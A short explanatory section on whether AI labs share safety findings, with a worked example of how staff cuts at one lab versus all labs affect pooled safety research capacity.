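### Do labs already share what they learn?

Safety researchers at different labs cooperate, so a lab that cut its safety team could still use what the others found. This may make each lab's safety work less fragile than it looks. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as explaining that no single team can think of all the situations worth testing. OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to find incidents it had missed for three months, and Anthropic then used the published details to build its simulations. In September Anthropic said it would regularly publish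 what it learns about how its models behave.

How much this helps depends on whether other labs are also cutting their safety teams. For example, if five labs each have 100 safety researchers, and 40% of each researcher's output is useful at the other labs, each lab benefits from the equivalent of 100 + 0.4 × 400 = 260 researchers. If one lab halves its team, it still has the equivalent of 50 + 160 = 210, a drop of only 19%. If all five halve their teams, each has the equivalent of 50 + 80 = 130, a drop of 50%.

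Sharing safety findings protects against trouble at one lab, such as the internal politics that may have deprived OpenAI's Superalignment team of compute. It protects much less against race pressure, which affects all the labs and also gives them reasons to share less. A safety finding can easily reveal how a lab trains its models, and Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to keep it from helping other developers.

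Each lab also has to do much of the work itself. Anthropic could learn from OpenAI's published account what to look for, but Anthropic's staff had to search their own transcripts and repair their own training environments.
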